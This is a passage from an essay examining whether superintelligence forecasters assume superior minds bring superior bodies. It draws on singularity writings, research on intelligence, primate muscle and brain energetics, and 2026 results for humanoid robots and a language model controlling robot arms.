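Moravec's forecast is also a small test of Rao's theory that people project the trait they live by. Moravec built robots for a living, and his successor to humanity has a body from the start. Good, a mathematician, described a machine that designs machines. Rao's theory would predict this difference, but a roboticist also knows more about robots than a mathematician does, so expertise could explain it as easily as vanity.

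### Kurzweil's rebuilt people

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has written more about superhuman bodies than any other well-known forecaster of the singularity. The bodies he describes are enhanced human ones. In *Human Body Version 2.0* (2003), he proposed replacing most of the human body with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells. He started with digestion. Our bodies evolved to hoard calories because the next hunting season might fail, which makes people fat and ill now that food is plentiful. Kurzweil wanted nanobots to carry nutrients straight into the blood from a special belt or undershirt, while people went on eating for pleasure.

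Kurzweil then went through the other organs. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had designed artificial red blood cells called respirocytes, which would let a person sprint at top speed for fifteen minutes without taking a breath. If the blood cells could also propel themselves, nobody would need a heart. The lungs, kidneys, liver and bowel could become unnecessary too. Kurzweil kept improved versions of the skin and mouth because people enjoy them, and he wanted a new, very strong skeleton that could repair itself. Finally, he proposed redesigning the brain.

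A person rebuilt like this would have superhuman physical traits, including endurance, toughness and self-repair. Kurzweil predicted that schoolchildren would outrun Olympic athletes. He wanted stronger bodies for health, long life and enjoyment, not so that their owners could defeat or replace anybody. In the same essay he remarked that most work now takes mental rather than physical effort.

Kurzweil's superman is an enhanced human being because Kurzweil starts with a human being and improves the parts, so its resemblance to us is not an objection. He does not assume that the improvements must arrive together, and writes that each organ will have "its own progression". Most of the designs could succeed or fail separately, so somebody could have respirocytes and an ordinary skeleton.

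The rebuilt body does not depend on superintelligence either. In 2003 Kurzweil expected the nutrient technology to be reasonably mature by the 2020s, well before 2045, the year he later gave for the singularity. The designs he cited came from human researchers. Kurzweil (2006) told an audience that replacing a tenth of a person's red cells with respirocytes would be enough for the fifteen-minute sprint, and he described Freitas's artificial blood cells as "circa 2020 scenarios". Six years after 2020, respirocytes are still only a design. Kurzweil's physical forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, but its failure is not evidence about whether a machine can outthink people.

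Nanobots also connect Kurzweil's two projects. In a passage quoted in a review of *The Singularity Is Near* in The New York Review of Books, he argues that once machine intelligence has a foothold in the human brain, it will grow exponentially until the non-biological part of our thinking predominates. Nanobots in the brain would provide much of that foothold. This merger of people and machines requires devices inside the brain, but it doesn't require the sprinting or the self-repairing skeleton that the same technology would make possible.

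Kurzweil comes closest to treating mind and body as a necessary pair when he explains the past. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he attributes human uniqueness to an intelligence just above a critical threshold and to thumbs that let us "manipulate the universe to our will". By this account, a species with our brains but no means of grasping would not have built computers. But thumbs are an ordinary human trait, and Kurzweil does not suggest that our successors will prevail by having better ones.

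His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both strands. According to Business Standard, he expects machines to outdo everyone in "every skill possessed by any human" before the decade ends. Taken literally, this includes plastering and gymnastics, which an AI could not demonstrate without some kind of body. He has moved his forecast for nanobots to the 2030s, when he expects them to reach our brains through our capillaries. Nautilus describes a further step in which a person who died in an accident might return in a newly fabricated body. Its reviewer complains that Kurzweil treats technological progress as a straight line when its history is full of dead ends, and respirocytes are a fair example of one.

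### Mind first, matter afterwards

Other forecasters expect a superhuman mind to come first and produce the physical changes. Bostrom described this order in 1998, in a comment on Vinge's essay. He thought the two most important future technologies were superintelligence and mature molecular manufacturing, which means building almost any object molecule by molecule. He expected either one to lead to the other fairly soon, since a superintelligence could quickly work out how to do molecular manufacturing, and molecular manufacturing could produce computers powerful enough to run a superintelligence.

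Bostrom then asked what would happen if molecular manufacturing or superintelligence arrived without the other. With molecular manufacturing alone, he expected technology to advance very fast by present standards, but he did not expect a singularity, because somebody would still have to solve the enormous problem of designing complex machines. It would probably take several years before most things were made by molecular manufacturing. With superintelligence alone, he thought there might still be a singularity. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, although nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

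Bostrom added the qualification that the change would look especially radical if we count subjective experience and intelligent processing among the important features of the world. Someone who cares mainly about houses, crops and roads might notice much less. Part of the disagreement about whether a bodiless superintelligence would transform the world is therefore about which changes count.

His comparison is about physical capability but leaves out the superintelligence's own body. He expected a superintelligence to eventually spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, which takes a great deal of machinery. But he presented the machinery as a consequence of the intelligence and did not say that the superintelligence would need to be strong to build it.

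The Australian writer Damien Broderick, commenting in the same discussion, also expected improvements in our minds to lead to changes in our bodies. He pictured people rewriting their DNA, escaping death and changing sex "from the chromosomes up", all with the guidance of augmented minds. Broderick calls the singularity "the Spike", after the shape of the curve of technological progress, and new bodies are among the changes he hopes to see after it.

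Some organisations campaigning on the subject took the same view. Michael Anissimov was media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence when he co-wrote a popular series on the singularity for the magazine GOOD. In *Is superhuman intelligence feasible, or even desirable?*, Anissimov and Mijic define the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. They say the technologies this superintelligence would create could profoundly alter "even our bodies and minds". Their definition does not mention the superintelligence having a body.

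In Anissimov and Mijic's article, an imaginary sceptic asks how anyone can expect "superintelligent robots" this century when programmers cannot write a decent operating system. They reply that artificial intelligence could reach the human level if it had a good organising theory, and say nothing more about robots. Because they invented the sceptic, the exchange is weak evidence about real sceptics, but it shows how easily a discussion of intelligence can turn to bodies.

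### A mind in a data centre

In more recent forecasts, the heads of AI companies mention bodies mainly to say that the first systems will not have them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do through a computer. It would have no physical body, but it could operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for itself. Amodei repeated the description in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

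A biologist who is confined to her office but can send instructions to a well-equipped laboratory is in much the same position. She can't work at the bench herself, but she keeps much of her physical capability. How much she can achieve depends on what the laboratory contains and how well the people or machines there follow her instructions. So Amodei's description includes physical capability from the beginning, but that capability belongs mostly to equipment that other people have already built.

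Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, treats robots as a separate and later development. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the takeoff had started, although robots were not yet walking the streets. His claim that it had started therefore does not depend on robots. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also imagined humanoid robots building more robots, which would speed up progress that was already under way.

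Altman's order is almost the reverse of Moravec's. Moravec put housework in the first decade and reasoning in the fourth, while Altman puts insight first and physical work a year later. Both forecasts end with machines that are mentally and physically capable. If abilities had to arrive in a fixed order, at least one of these forecasts would be impossible, but neither man argues that the order is fixed.

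### Whom the charge fits

| Forecaster | What the forecast contains about bodies | Place of the physical part |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No particular body; the machine excels at intellectual work | Absent |
| Vinge, 1993 | Different bodies for different routes to superhuman intelligence | Absent from the definition |
| Moravec, 1994 | Human-sized robots first, self-designed bodies later | Premise for a human-level mind; superhuman bodies are a later product |
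| Bostrom, 1998 | Molecular manufacturing and expansion into space | Later product; a singularity might happen without molecular manufacturing |
| Broderick, 1998 | Rewritten DNA and escape from death | Later product |
| Kurzweil, 2003 to 2024 | Human organs replaced with better ones | Parallel product of the same technology, starting before the singularity |
| Anissimov and Mijic | Altered human bodies | Later product |
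| Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | No body; use of existing tools and robots | Absent at first, possible later product |
| Altman, 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks | Later product |

None of these forecasters argues that a superintelligence must have a superior body because it has a superior mind. Moravec comes closest, and critics could cite his phrase "in mind and body" as evidence of projection. But he gives reasons for the body that critics can examine, namely that robots must fit into human buildings and that a reasoning program needs information about the world. If these reasons are wrong, he made a mistake about engineering, and accusing him of projection adds nothing to the criticism.

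Kurzweil does join superior minds to superior bodies, but as separate improvements he wants people to make, not because he assumes that one brings the other. The proper objections to Kurzweil are that these improvements are much harder than he expects and that his dates have already slipped.

The charge of projection fits readers who picture a steel android better than it fits the forecasters. Moravec and Kurzweil both discuss physical strength, so it is wrong to say that the forecasters forgot about it. The list covers only a selection of prominent authors, and some less careful enthusiast has no doubt made the mistake in print, but one such example would not show that the whole literature makes it.

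There is much more evidence for the complaint about ranking. Bostrom thought that superintelligence without molecular manufacturing might bring a singularity, but that molecular manufacturing without superintelligence would not. He therefore ranked intelligence above the most powerful physical tool he could imagine. Anissimov and Mijic ask whether a more intelligent species might replace us and answer that it "certainly could", citing evolutionary and human history. They do not ask the same about a stronger or tougher species. Their appeal to evolution can be checked, since other animals have combined brains, hands and strength in many different proportions.

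## Whether abilities come together in humans and other animals

A person with a large vocabulary is more likely than most to be good at arithmetic and at rotating shapes in her head. When many people take a varied set of mental tests, scores on most pairs of tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Anyone who thinks of intelligence as a single quantity that a superintelligence would have more of can cite this pattern as evidence. Critics who say that this combination of abilities is peculiar to humans have to explain the correlations some other way.

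### The general factor of intelligence

Psychologists summarise the correlations with a general factor, or *g*. They often calculate it as the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, and it predicts school results, job performance and income. It also depends little on the choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that when a large group takes two different batteries of varied tests, the two general factors correlate highly. The pattern has exceptions. *g versus c* points out that tables of correlations between individual test items often include low, zero and even negative values.

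The arithmetic is easy if every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$. With $n$ tests, the general factor then accounts for this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.4 give a share of 46 per cent. The formula uses only the correlations, so the result is the same whatever causes them.

Researchers still don't know why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The obvious explanation is that people have some general mental ability that every test draws on. The sampling model, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916 and Edward Thorndike in 1927, explains the correlations without a general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, in this model, any two tests share some basic mental processes, and this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. Suppose a mind contains a thousand independent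 processes and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their processes, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, and ten such tests give a general factor that accounts for 55 per cent of the variance in scores. That is within the range psychologists find in real people, even though nobody in this imaginary population has a general ability.

If people have a general mental ability, a superintelligence with much more of it might be better at every mental task, but if the sampling model is right, engineers could improve the processes used in algebra without improving others.

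The general factor, *g*, measures differences between people. An ability that everybody had to the same degree would contribute nothing to it, however important the ability was, and a machine might lack that ability. So we can't infer from *g* whether a machine that is superb at algebra will also understand a joke.

It is also unclear how far the pattern extends to other species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports something like a general factor in pigeons, but *A Modular Mind* describes a study of chimpanzees in which a single factor was not enough to explain differences in performance. Poor measurement could explain some of the disagreement. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* notes that two animal tests may correlate weakly simply because they are imprecise.

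### Kelly and Felten on a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, he challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. He says no measurement exists that could do it. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could match, but its other abilities are dim compared to ours. Kelly regards human intelligence as another specialised set of abilities, which evolved to keep one species alive, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

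The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that intelligence can be meaningfully compared even if it has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, but every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten because they are all better than he is at every one of those skills. A machine could be more intelligent than a person in the same way. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, so there might be no single moment when they became smarter.

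Felten's comparison relies on what mathematicians call dominance. One player dominates another if she is at least as good at everything and better at something, so there is no need to weigh throwing against hitting. But dominance leaves many pairs unranked. If two minds differed at random in ten independent abilities, the chance that a given one would be better at all ten is 1 in 1,024. Baseball players don't differ from Felten at random, because clubs pick and train them for all the skills together. A machine that dominated people would presumably also need a process that improved all its abilities, whether deliberately or as a side effect.

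Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", which is close to dominance on every dimension, so Kelly's point about dimensions doesn't refute it. But someone still has to list the domains. A commenter on Felten's post observed that we know pretty well what skills a centre fielder needs, and asked whether we understand intelligence nearly as well.

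Kelly also argues against dominance itself, citing an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. He concludes that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This is persuasive if the two have the same resources, but a generalist with more resources may still win. A large hospital treats every kind of illness and may still be better at heart surgery than a small clinic that does nothing else. A superintelligence would also only have to beat people, so it could lose to a specialised chess program and still be a superintelligence.

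He compares this to physical abilities. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anybody, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. That was true when he wrote it, though nobody had much reason to build such a machine, since a factory owner who needs a crane and a sewing machine can buy one of each.

### Tall people and clever people

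Some mental and physical traits go together in humans, but only weakly. Taller people tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* puts the usual correlation at about 0.1 to 0.2, so height accounts for about 1 to 4 per cent of the variance in IQ. If you picked two people at random, the taller one would also have the higher IQ about 53 to 56 per cent of the time (assuming both traits follow bell curves), against 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated. A man among the tallest 2 or 3 per cent would have an expected IQ only 3 to 6 points above average.

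Researchers have studied twins to find out why height and IQ are linked. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's height predicts the other twin's IQ better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably affect both traits. If it predicts IQ equally well in both kinds of pair, the more likely cause is something the twins shared while growing up, such as food or family circumstances.

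Studies disagree about how much of the association between height and intelligence is genetic. Among male Norwegian conscripts, shared environment explained 56 per cent of it and overlapping genetic effects 35 per cent. A study of Swedish twins gave similar figures, 59 and 31 per cent. But in four groups of Dutch twins, genes accounted for all of it. A *Correction* (2014) to the paper on height and IQ estimates the genetic correlation at 0.13 in males and 0.22 in females. A genetic correlation doesn't prove that any gene affects both traits. If tall people tend to have children with clever people, their children will inherit genes for both, and the traits will become associated in the population.

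*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* cites evidence, as background to its work on mice, that intelligence also predicts health and survival in humans. A tougher body is only one possible reason. A more intelligent person may outlive someone with the same constitution because she understands her prescription, earns enough to live in a dry house and avoids dangerous jobs.

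We can learn very little from these correlations about other kinds of being. The proposed causes include childhood nutrition, human genes and the choice of a partner, none of which a computer has. A correlation within one species can also hide a trade-off. Households with large homes tend to have expensive cars because rich households have more to spend on everything, even though no household can spend the same money on both. Similarly, well-fed children may grow both taller and cleverer than hungry ones even if the brain and the rest of the body compete for food inside every child. Comparing species helps to show whether minds and bodies trade off in evolution.

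### Chimpanzee muscle

Stories about the strength of chimpanzees go back at least to the 1920s, when early tests suggested that they were three or four times as strong as men of the same weight. *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* recommends scepticism about those tests because their methods had problems and their results had not been replicated. O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017), in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution*, reviewed the available data and found that, relative to its mass, chimpanzee muscle performed about 1.5 times as well as human muscle on average.

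To find the cause, O'Neill and his colleagues measured how much force single chimpanzee muscle fibres could exert and how fast they could shorten. The fibres were much like human ones in both respects, but chimpanzees have longer fibres and a different mixture of types. About 67 per cent of their fibres are fast-twitch, which are powerful but tire quickly. *Chimpanzee 'super strength' and what it might mean in human muscle evolution* (Lathrop, 2017) reports that this is about twice the human proportion. When the researchers put these measurements into a computer model of whole muscles, the chimpanzee muscle produced 1.35 times as much dynamic force and power as a human muscle of similar size.

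Tests on whole animals can give a larger gap. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* describes an experiment in which 42 humans, 5 chimpanzees and 6 macaques pulled on adjustable weights. The humans were only about half as strong as the other primates, even though they included university basketball players and professional mountain climbers, according to *Jocks versus Geeks*. But the apparatus may have given some species better leverage, and the animals may have tried harder because they were pulling for food. The muscle measurements are better evidence about muscle, and *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers* (Degens, Bobbert and Scholz, 2025) gives them some independent support. It found that bonobo and human fibres of the same type generate similar power for their volume, though all 49 bonobo fibres came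 from one animal.

So the cleverer of the two species has weaker muscles. Anyone who used humans as a guide to superior minds would have to predict, as Wells's professor did in 1893, that our successor will have a weaker body than ours.

But we can't conclude that humans gave up strength in exchange for intelligence. Human muscles are mostly slow-twitch, which suits them to travelling long distances, and this mixture of fibres was unusual among the species the researchers compared. O'Neill and his colleagues propose that our ancestors lost power over the past seven or eight million years because natural selection favoured repetitive movement that used little energy. On this account, humans lost strength as they gained endurance, which could have happened without any change in the brain. The researchers who ran the pulling experiment suspect a closer connection between strength and intelligence,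 because muscle and brain chemistry both changed unusually fast in our lineage, though the two changes may have had separate causes.

Hands are a better candidate for a physical trait that evolved together with the mind. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, a study of 95 living and fossil primate species, tested whether selection for skilful handling altered the thumbs of tool users and also required more brain tissue to control them. A dexterous hand is of little use without a brain that can control it, which is a reason for the two to evolve together. That reason does not extend to strength or toughness.

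### What a large brain costs

*The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (Aiello and Wheeler, 1995) presents the best-known theory of how humans could meet the energy needs of their brains. Brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same weight of resting muscle, and the human brain is much larger than normal for an animal of our size. Yet our bodies use about as much energy at rest as expected for an average mammal of the same weight, so some other part of the body must use less than expected.

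Aiello and Wheeler compared the organs of a standard 65-kilogram human with those predicted for a typical primate of the same weight. The heart and kidneys were about the expected size. The brain was 850 grams heavier than expected, and the gut was 781 grams lighter, only about 60 per cent of its predicted weight. Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, gives the energy use of each tissue, from which we can work out that the two differences almost exactly cancel:

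$$0.850 \text{ kg} \times 11.2 \text{ W/kg} \approx 9.5 \text{ W (extra brain)}$$

$$0.781 \text{ kg} \times 12.2 \text{ W/kg} \approx 9.5 \text{ W (missing gut)}$$

A small gut can't digest large amounts of leaves, so the theory also requires our ancestors to have switched to richer food such as meat. Other primates also seemed to fit the theory. Across 18 species, those with relatively large brains tended to have relatively small guts, with a correlation of −0.69.

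The theory does not claim that humans lost muscle to free energy for the brain, and Aiello rules this out. Resting muscle uses only about half a watt per kilogram, so to save 9.5 watts a human body would have had to replace 19 kilograms of muscle, or 70 per cent of the total, with tissue that used no energy at all.

Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the hypothesis on 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. They compared brain size with body weight excluding fat, because a fat animal's brain would otherwise seem small for its weight. They found no tendency for the gut, or any other expensive organ, to be smaller in large-brained species, and they considered the hypothesis refuted.

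They did find that species with larger brains carried less fat. Their explanation is that fat and brains are alternative protections against starvation, because an animal can either live off its reserves or think of another way to find food. Humans have both, perhaps because fat hampers us relatively little when we walk. Navarrete and her colleagues suggest that our ancestors met their brains' energy needs through a steadier food supply and by saving energy on movement, growth and reproduction. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* mentions that we save energy by growing up slowly and by walking on two legs, which takes less effort than knuckle-walking or climbing.

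An animal can also burn more energy to support a larger brain. *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution* (Isler and van Schaik, 2006) found that mammals with larger brains tend to have higher resting metabolic rates, which contradicts one of Aiello and Wheeler's starting points.

The original theory has more support in fish. Scientific American reported an experiment in which guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and 19 per cent fewer offspring. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) found that larger brains also went with smaller guts in the cichlids of Lake Tanganyika. However, *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) found that mice bred for a high resting metabolism had bigger guts and no bigger brains, yet did better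 than other mice at cognitive tasks.

In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition*, Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) scanned 70 young South Asian women to look for a trade-off within our own species. Their estimates suggested that investing more in the brain meant investing less in muscle and other organs, but the margins of error included both no effect and the opposite effect. They also cite earlier evidence that brains and muscle trade off across primates, so Aiello's calculation may not settle the question for muscle.

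The evidence suggests that animals have to meet the demands of large brains somehow, but that different lineages do so in different ways. It does not show that a given gain in intelligence comes with a fixed loss of strength.

### Four animals and four traits

The results are mixed when we rank a human, a chimpanzee, an elephant and a crow on four traits, with 1 as the best. The ranks are rough, and the order of the human and the chimpanzee for strength relies on the pulling experiment.

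| Trait | Human | Chimpanzee | Elephant | Crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tools made | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Pulling strength | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Reaching a treetop unaided | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Length of life | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

None of these four animals dominates another in Felten's sense. Even the crow, which is the weakest and shortest-lived, can reach a treetop faster than the other three. Kelly is right about these four, at least for mental and physical abilities taken together.

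We could force the animals into a single order by adding up their ranks, with the lowest total winning. The human wins with 8 points, followed by the chimpanzee with 9, the elephant with 11 and the crow with 12. But if we count strength and climbing twice, the chimpanzee wins with 13 points to the human's 14. The winner depends on the weights, and the table gives no basis for choosing them.

Somebody who says that humans obviously come first is giving most of the weight to tools, or to the intelligence behind them. There may be an excellent reason to do so if the question is which species displaces the others. But that reason would have to come from what happened when species competed, such as when modern humans met the Neanderthals, and not from a list of what each species is good at.

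### Which trade-offs a machine would inherit

The animal evidence supports the critics' premise that the human set of abilities is the product of one lineage. Other lineages have different combinations, such as strength without much toolmaking, or flight with a little toolmaking. The evidence also gives some reason to expect trade-offs in any animal that evolves a better brain than ours, because such an animal would have to find and digest its own food and divide the energy among its organs.

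A designed system need not face the same trade-offs. In Aiello's figures, the human brain uses about 15 of the 91 watts the body uses at rest, and it draws on the same food as the muscles. A computer in one building and an excavator in another can run on separate energy supplies, so a bigger computer doesn't make the excavator weaker. Engineers also don't have to reach their design through a long series of ancestors that all survived and bred. Having 19 per cent fewer offspring is a serious disadvantage for a guppy, but robots don't need offspring if a factory can build more of them.

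Some trade-offs come from geometry and apply to machines as well as animals. If an animal doubles in length, width and height, its weight increases eightfold, but the cross-section of its muscles, which largely determines their strength, increases only fourfold. This is part of the reason elephants don't climb trees, and an elephant-sized robot would also have trouble climbing them. A system that controls several bodies can avoid the trade-off by using a crane to lift heavy loads and a drone to reach treetops.

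The trade-offs in animals are a poor reason to expect a superintelligence to be physically weak. But the absence of those trade-offs in machines wouldn't make it strong, because someone would still have to build equipment such as cranes and drones.

Robot designers also face limits. A robot that carries its own computer has to run both the computer and the motors from one battery, which is rather like the problem our ancestors had. Designers can keep the computer elsewhere and connect it to the robot by radio, but then the robot has to wait for instructions and can't use the computer when it loses the signal.

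## Whether abilities come together in machines

Engineers can build a machine's mind and body separately, and they have made far more progress with minds. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. Also in September 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra, controlling a pair of simulated robot arms, succeeded in 22.48 per cent of its attempts at tasks such as pouring liquid into a cup and building a tower of blocks.

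### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines master adult reasoning tasks more easily than the perception and movement of a small child. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who forecast four generations of robots, recalled that computers in the 1960s did pure reasoning about as well as first-year college students. When researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers at the end of that decade, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed, and did much worse than a six-month-old baby. By 1994 Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person.

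Moravec explained the paradox by the age of the skills. Our ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving better than their competitors, and became extremely good at both. Rational thinking may be less than 100,000 years old, so we do it badly, but we didn't notice because no other species did it better. On this view, picking up a pawn is harder than playing chess, and people think otherwise because nearly everyone can pick up a pawn.

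Moravec expected more computing power to close the gap. From the circuitry of the retina, he estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten thousand of the supercomputers of his day, or ten trillion calculations a second. Nvidia's H200, a common chip in AI data centres, can do roughly a hundred times as many at low precision. His estimate may have been far too low, but if it was about right, robots have had enough computing power for years and have lacked something else.

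The age of a skill can't be the whole explanation either. Machines learned to run before they learned to handle objects. If older skills were always harder for machines, running should have come later, because animals ran long before primates had hands that could grasp.

### Robots that outrun people

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists similar improvements in other races. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) gives the winning times for the half-marathon, which was separate from the Games.

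| Race | Robots, 2025 | Robots, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |
| Half-marathon (winner) | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

Robots and people compete under different rules and conditions, so these are not official records, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* also notes. But the robots did cover the distances on two legs, and a year earlier they were far slower than good human runners.

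The sprinting robots could do little else at that speed. The day before its fastest run, Tiangong Ultra finished in 8.86 seconds, hit the padded barrier behind the line and fell over with sparks flying from its waist. According to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), the engineer Dennis Hong called the run a significant milestone but thought the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. Only one team finished the 4 × 100 metres relay, in more than four minutes, compared with a human record of under 37 seconds. A member of that team said the baton exchange was one of the biggest difficulties.

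Honor's D1, the robot that won the half-marathon, had no hands. Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) describes simple blade-like appendages that suit it to running, and a liquid-cooling system for its joint motors. D1 steered itself, but people remotely controlled about 60 per cent of the robots in the race. People still win easily over longer distances. *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* (Krywko, 2026) gives the dog's time as 4 hours 19 minutes 52 seconds on one battery charge, more than twice as long as the best human runners take.

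As Kelly pointed out, machines have long been able to outrun and outlift people. A legged robot can go more places than a car, but a fast time on a clear track still shows only that it is fast. General physical competence would mean doing most of what an ordinary person can do with their body, in places nobody has prepared beforehand.

A firefighting contest at the same Games came closer to testing this. Each robot had 30 minutes at a real fire brigade to identify two hazardous substances, shut three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that three of the 12 teams that competed on 16 August finished. Rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision. One of the robots that finished moved slowly compared with human firefighters and needed two attempts to line up its hand with the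 extinguisher.

### Housework, mostly in simulation

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts robots' success rate on "real household tasks" at only 12 per cent. The word "real" is misleading, because the tasks were performed in a simulator. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* identifies the figure as the top team's score, 12.4 per cent, on the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark.

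Teams competed on the benchmark again in 2026, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest. The 100 tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A program controls a simulated robot with a mobile base, two arms, simple grippers and three cameras, and gets no human help during a run. A run counts as a full success only if the program meets every condition of the task. The time limit is 1.5 times the average time people took when steering the same robot by remote control, so even a successful run may be much slower than a person doing the task by hand.

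Larchenko and his colleagues came ninth, with full success in 27.3 per cent of runs. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports 45.4 per cent. Both teams measured their own results. The 2026 contest had twice as many tasks as the one before and allowed less time, so 12.4 and 45.4 per cent aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is large.

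Most entrants use vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn images and instructions into movements. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), an account of the winning entry in the first contest, looks at why such a model fails. Long tasks were not hopeless merely because they were long. When the robot never completed a task, there was usually one step that required great precision, which people often failed too when they steered the robot, or a sequence that it had to follow exactly. Small failure rates also add up. If a robot gets each of ten steps right 92 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will finish the whole task only 43 per cent of the time:

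$$0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$$

The Shanghai team also tested real robots on 12 tabletop tasks, including storing things, preparing food and using tools, with 20 attempts at each. Their program succeeded in 57.92 per cent of attempts, against 26.67 per cent for π0.5, a model that many robotics teams use as a starting point. These results are better than those in the simulated contest, but the tabletop tasks are shorter than cooking a meal.

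Outside the laboratory, robots do best when they only have to travel. In a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that companies already use autonomous robots for navigation, such as delivering food in several cities, but not for most industrial and household tasks. Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, but those arms also show only a single trait, since they mostly repeat a fixed movement on parts that arrive in a fixed position.

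### A language model with robot arms

Astra had no special training for the arms it controlled in Zhang's experiment. It used camera images to choose where each gripper should go, and ordinary geometric software calculated the joint movements. In 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, it did better than all 40 specialised programs on the public leaderboard, the best of which succeeded 19.34 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Astra received written descriptions of the tasks and the specialised programs did not.

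The average conceals an enormous spread. These are some of the most lopsided tasks, with success rates in per cent:

| Task | Astra | Best specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60 | 4.7 |
| Solve an equation | 40 | 0 |
| Stack blocks according to an instruction | 40 | 2.7 |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4 | 42 |
| Insert tubes | 0 | 59.3 |
| Build a tower | 2 | 78.7 |

Astra does better than the specialised programs when the task is hard to understand, but worse when the movement is difficult. In one attempt at the tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. The program that reasons better is less dexterous here, even though both kinds of program control the same arms. This is better evidence for the critics' premise than a comparison between a chess computer and a forklift, which differ in almost every way.

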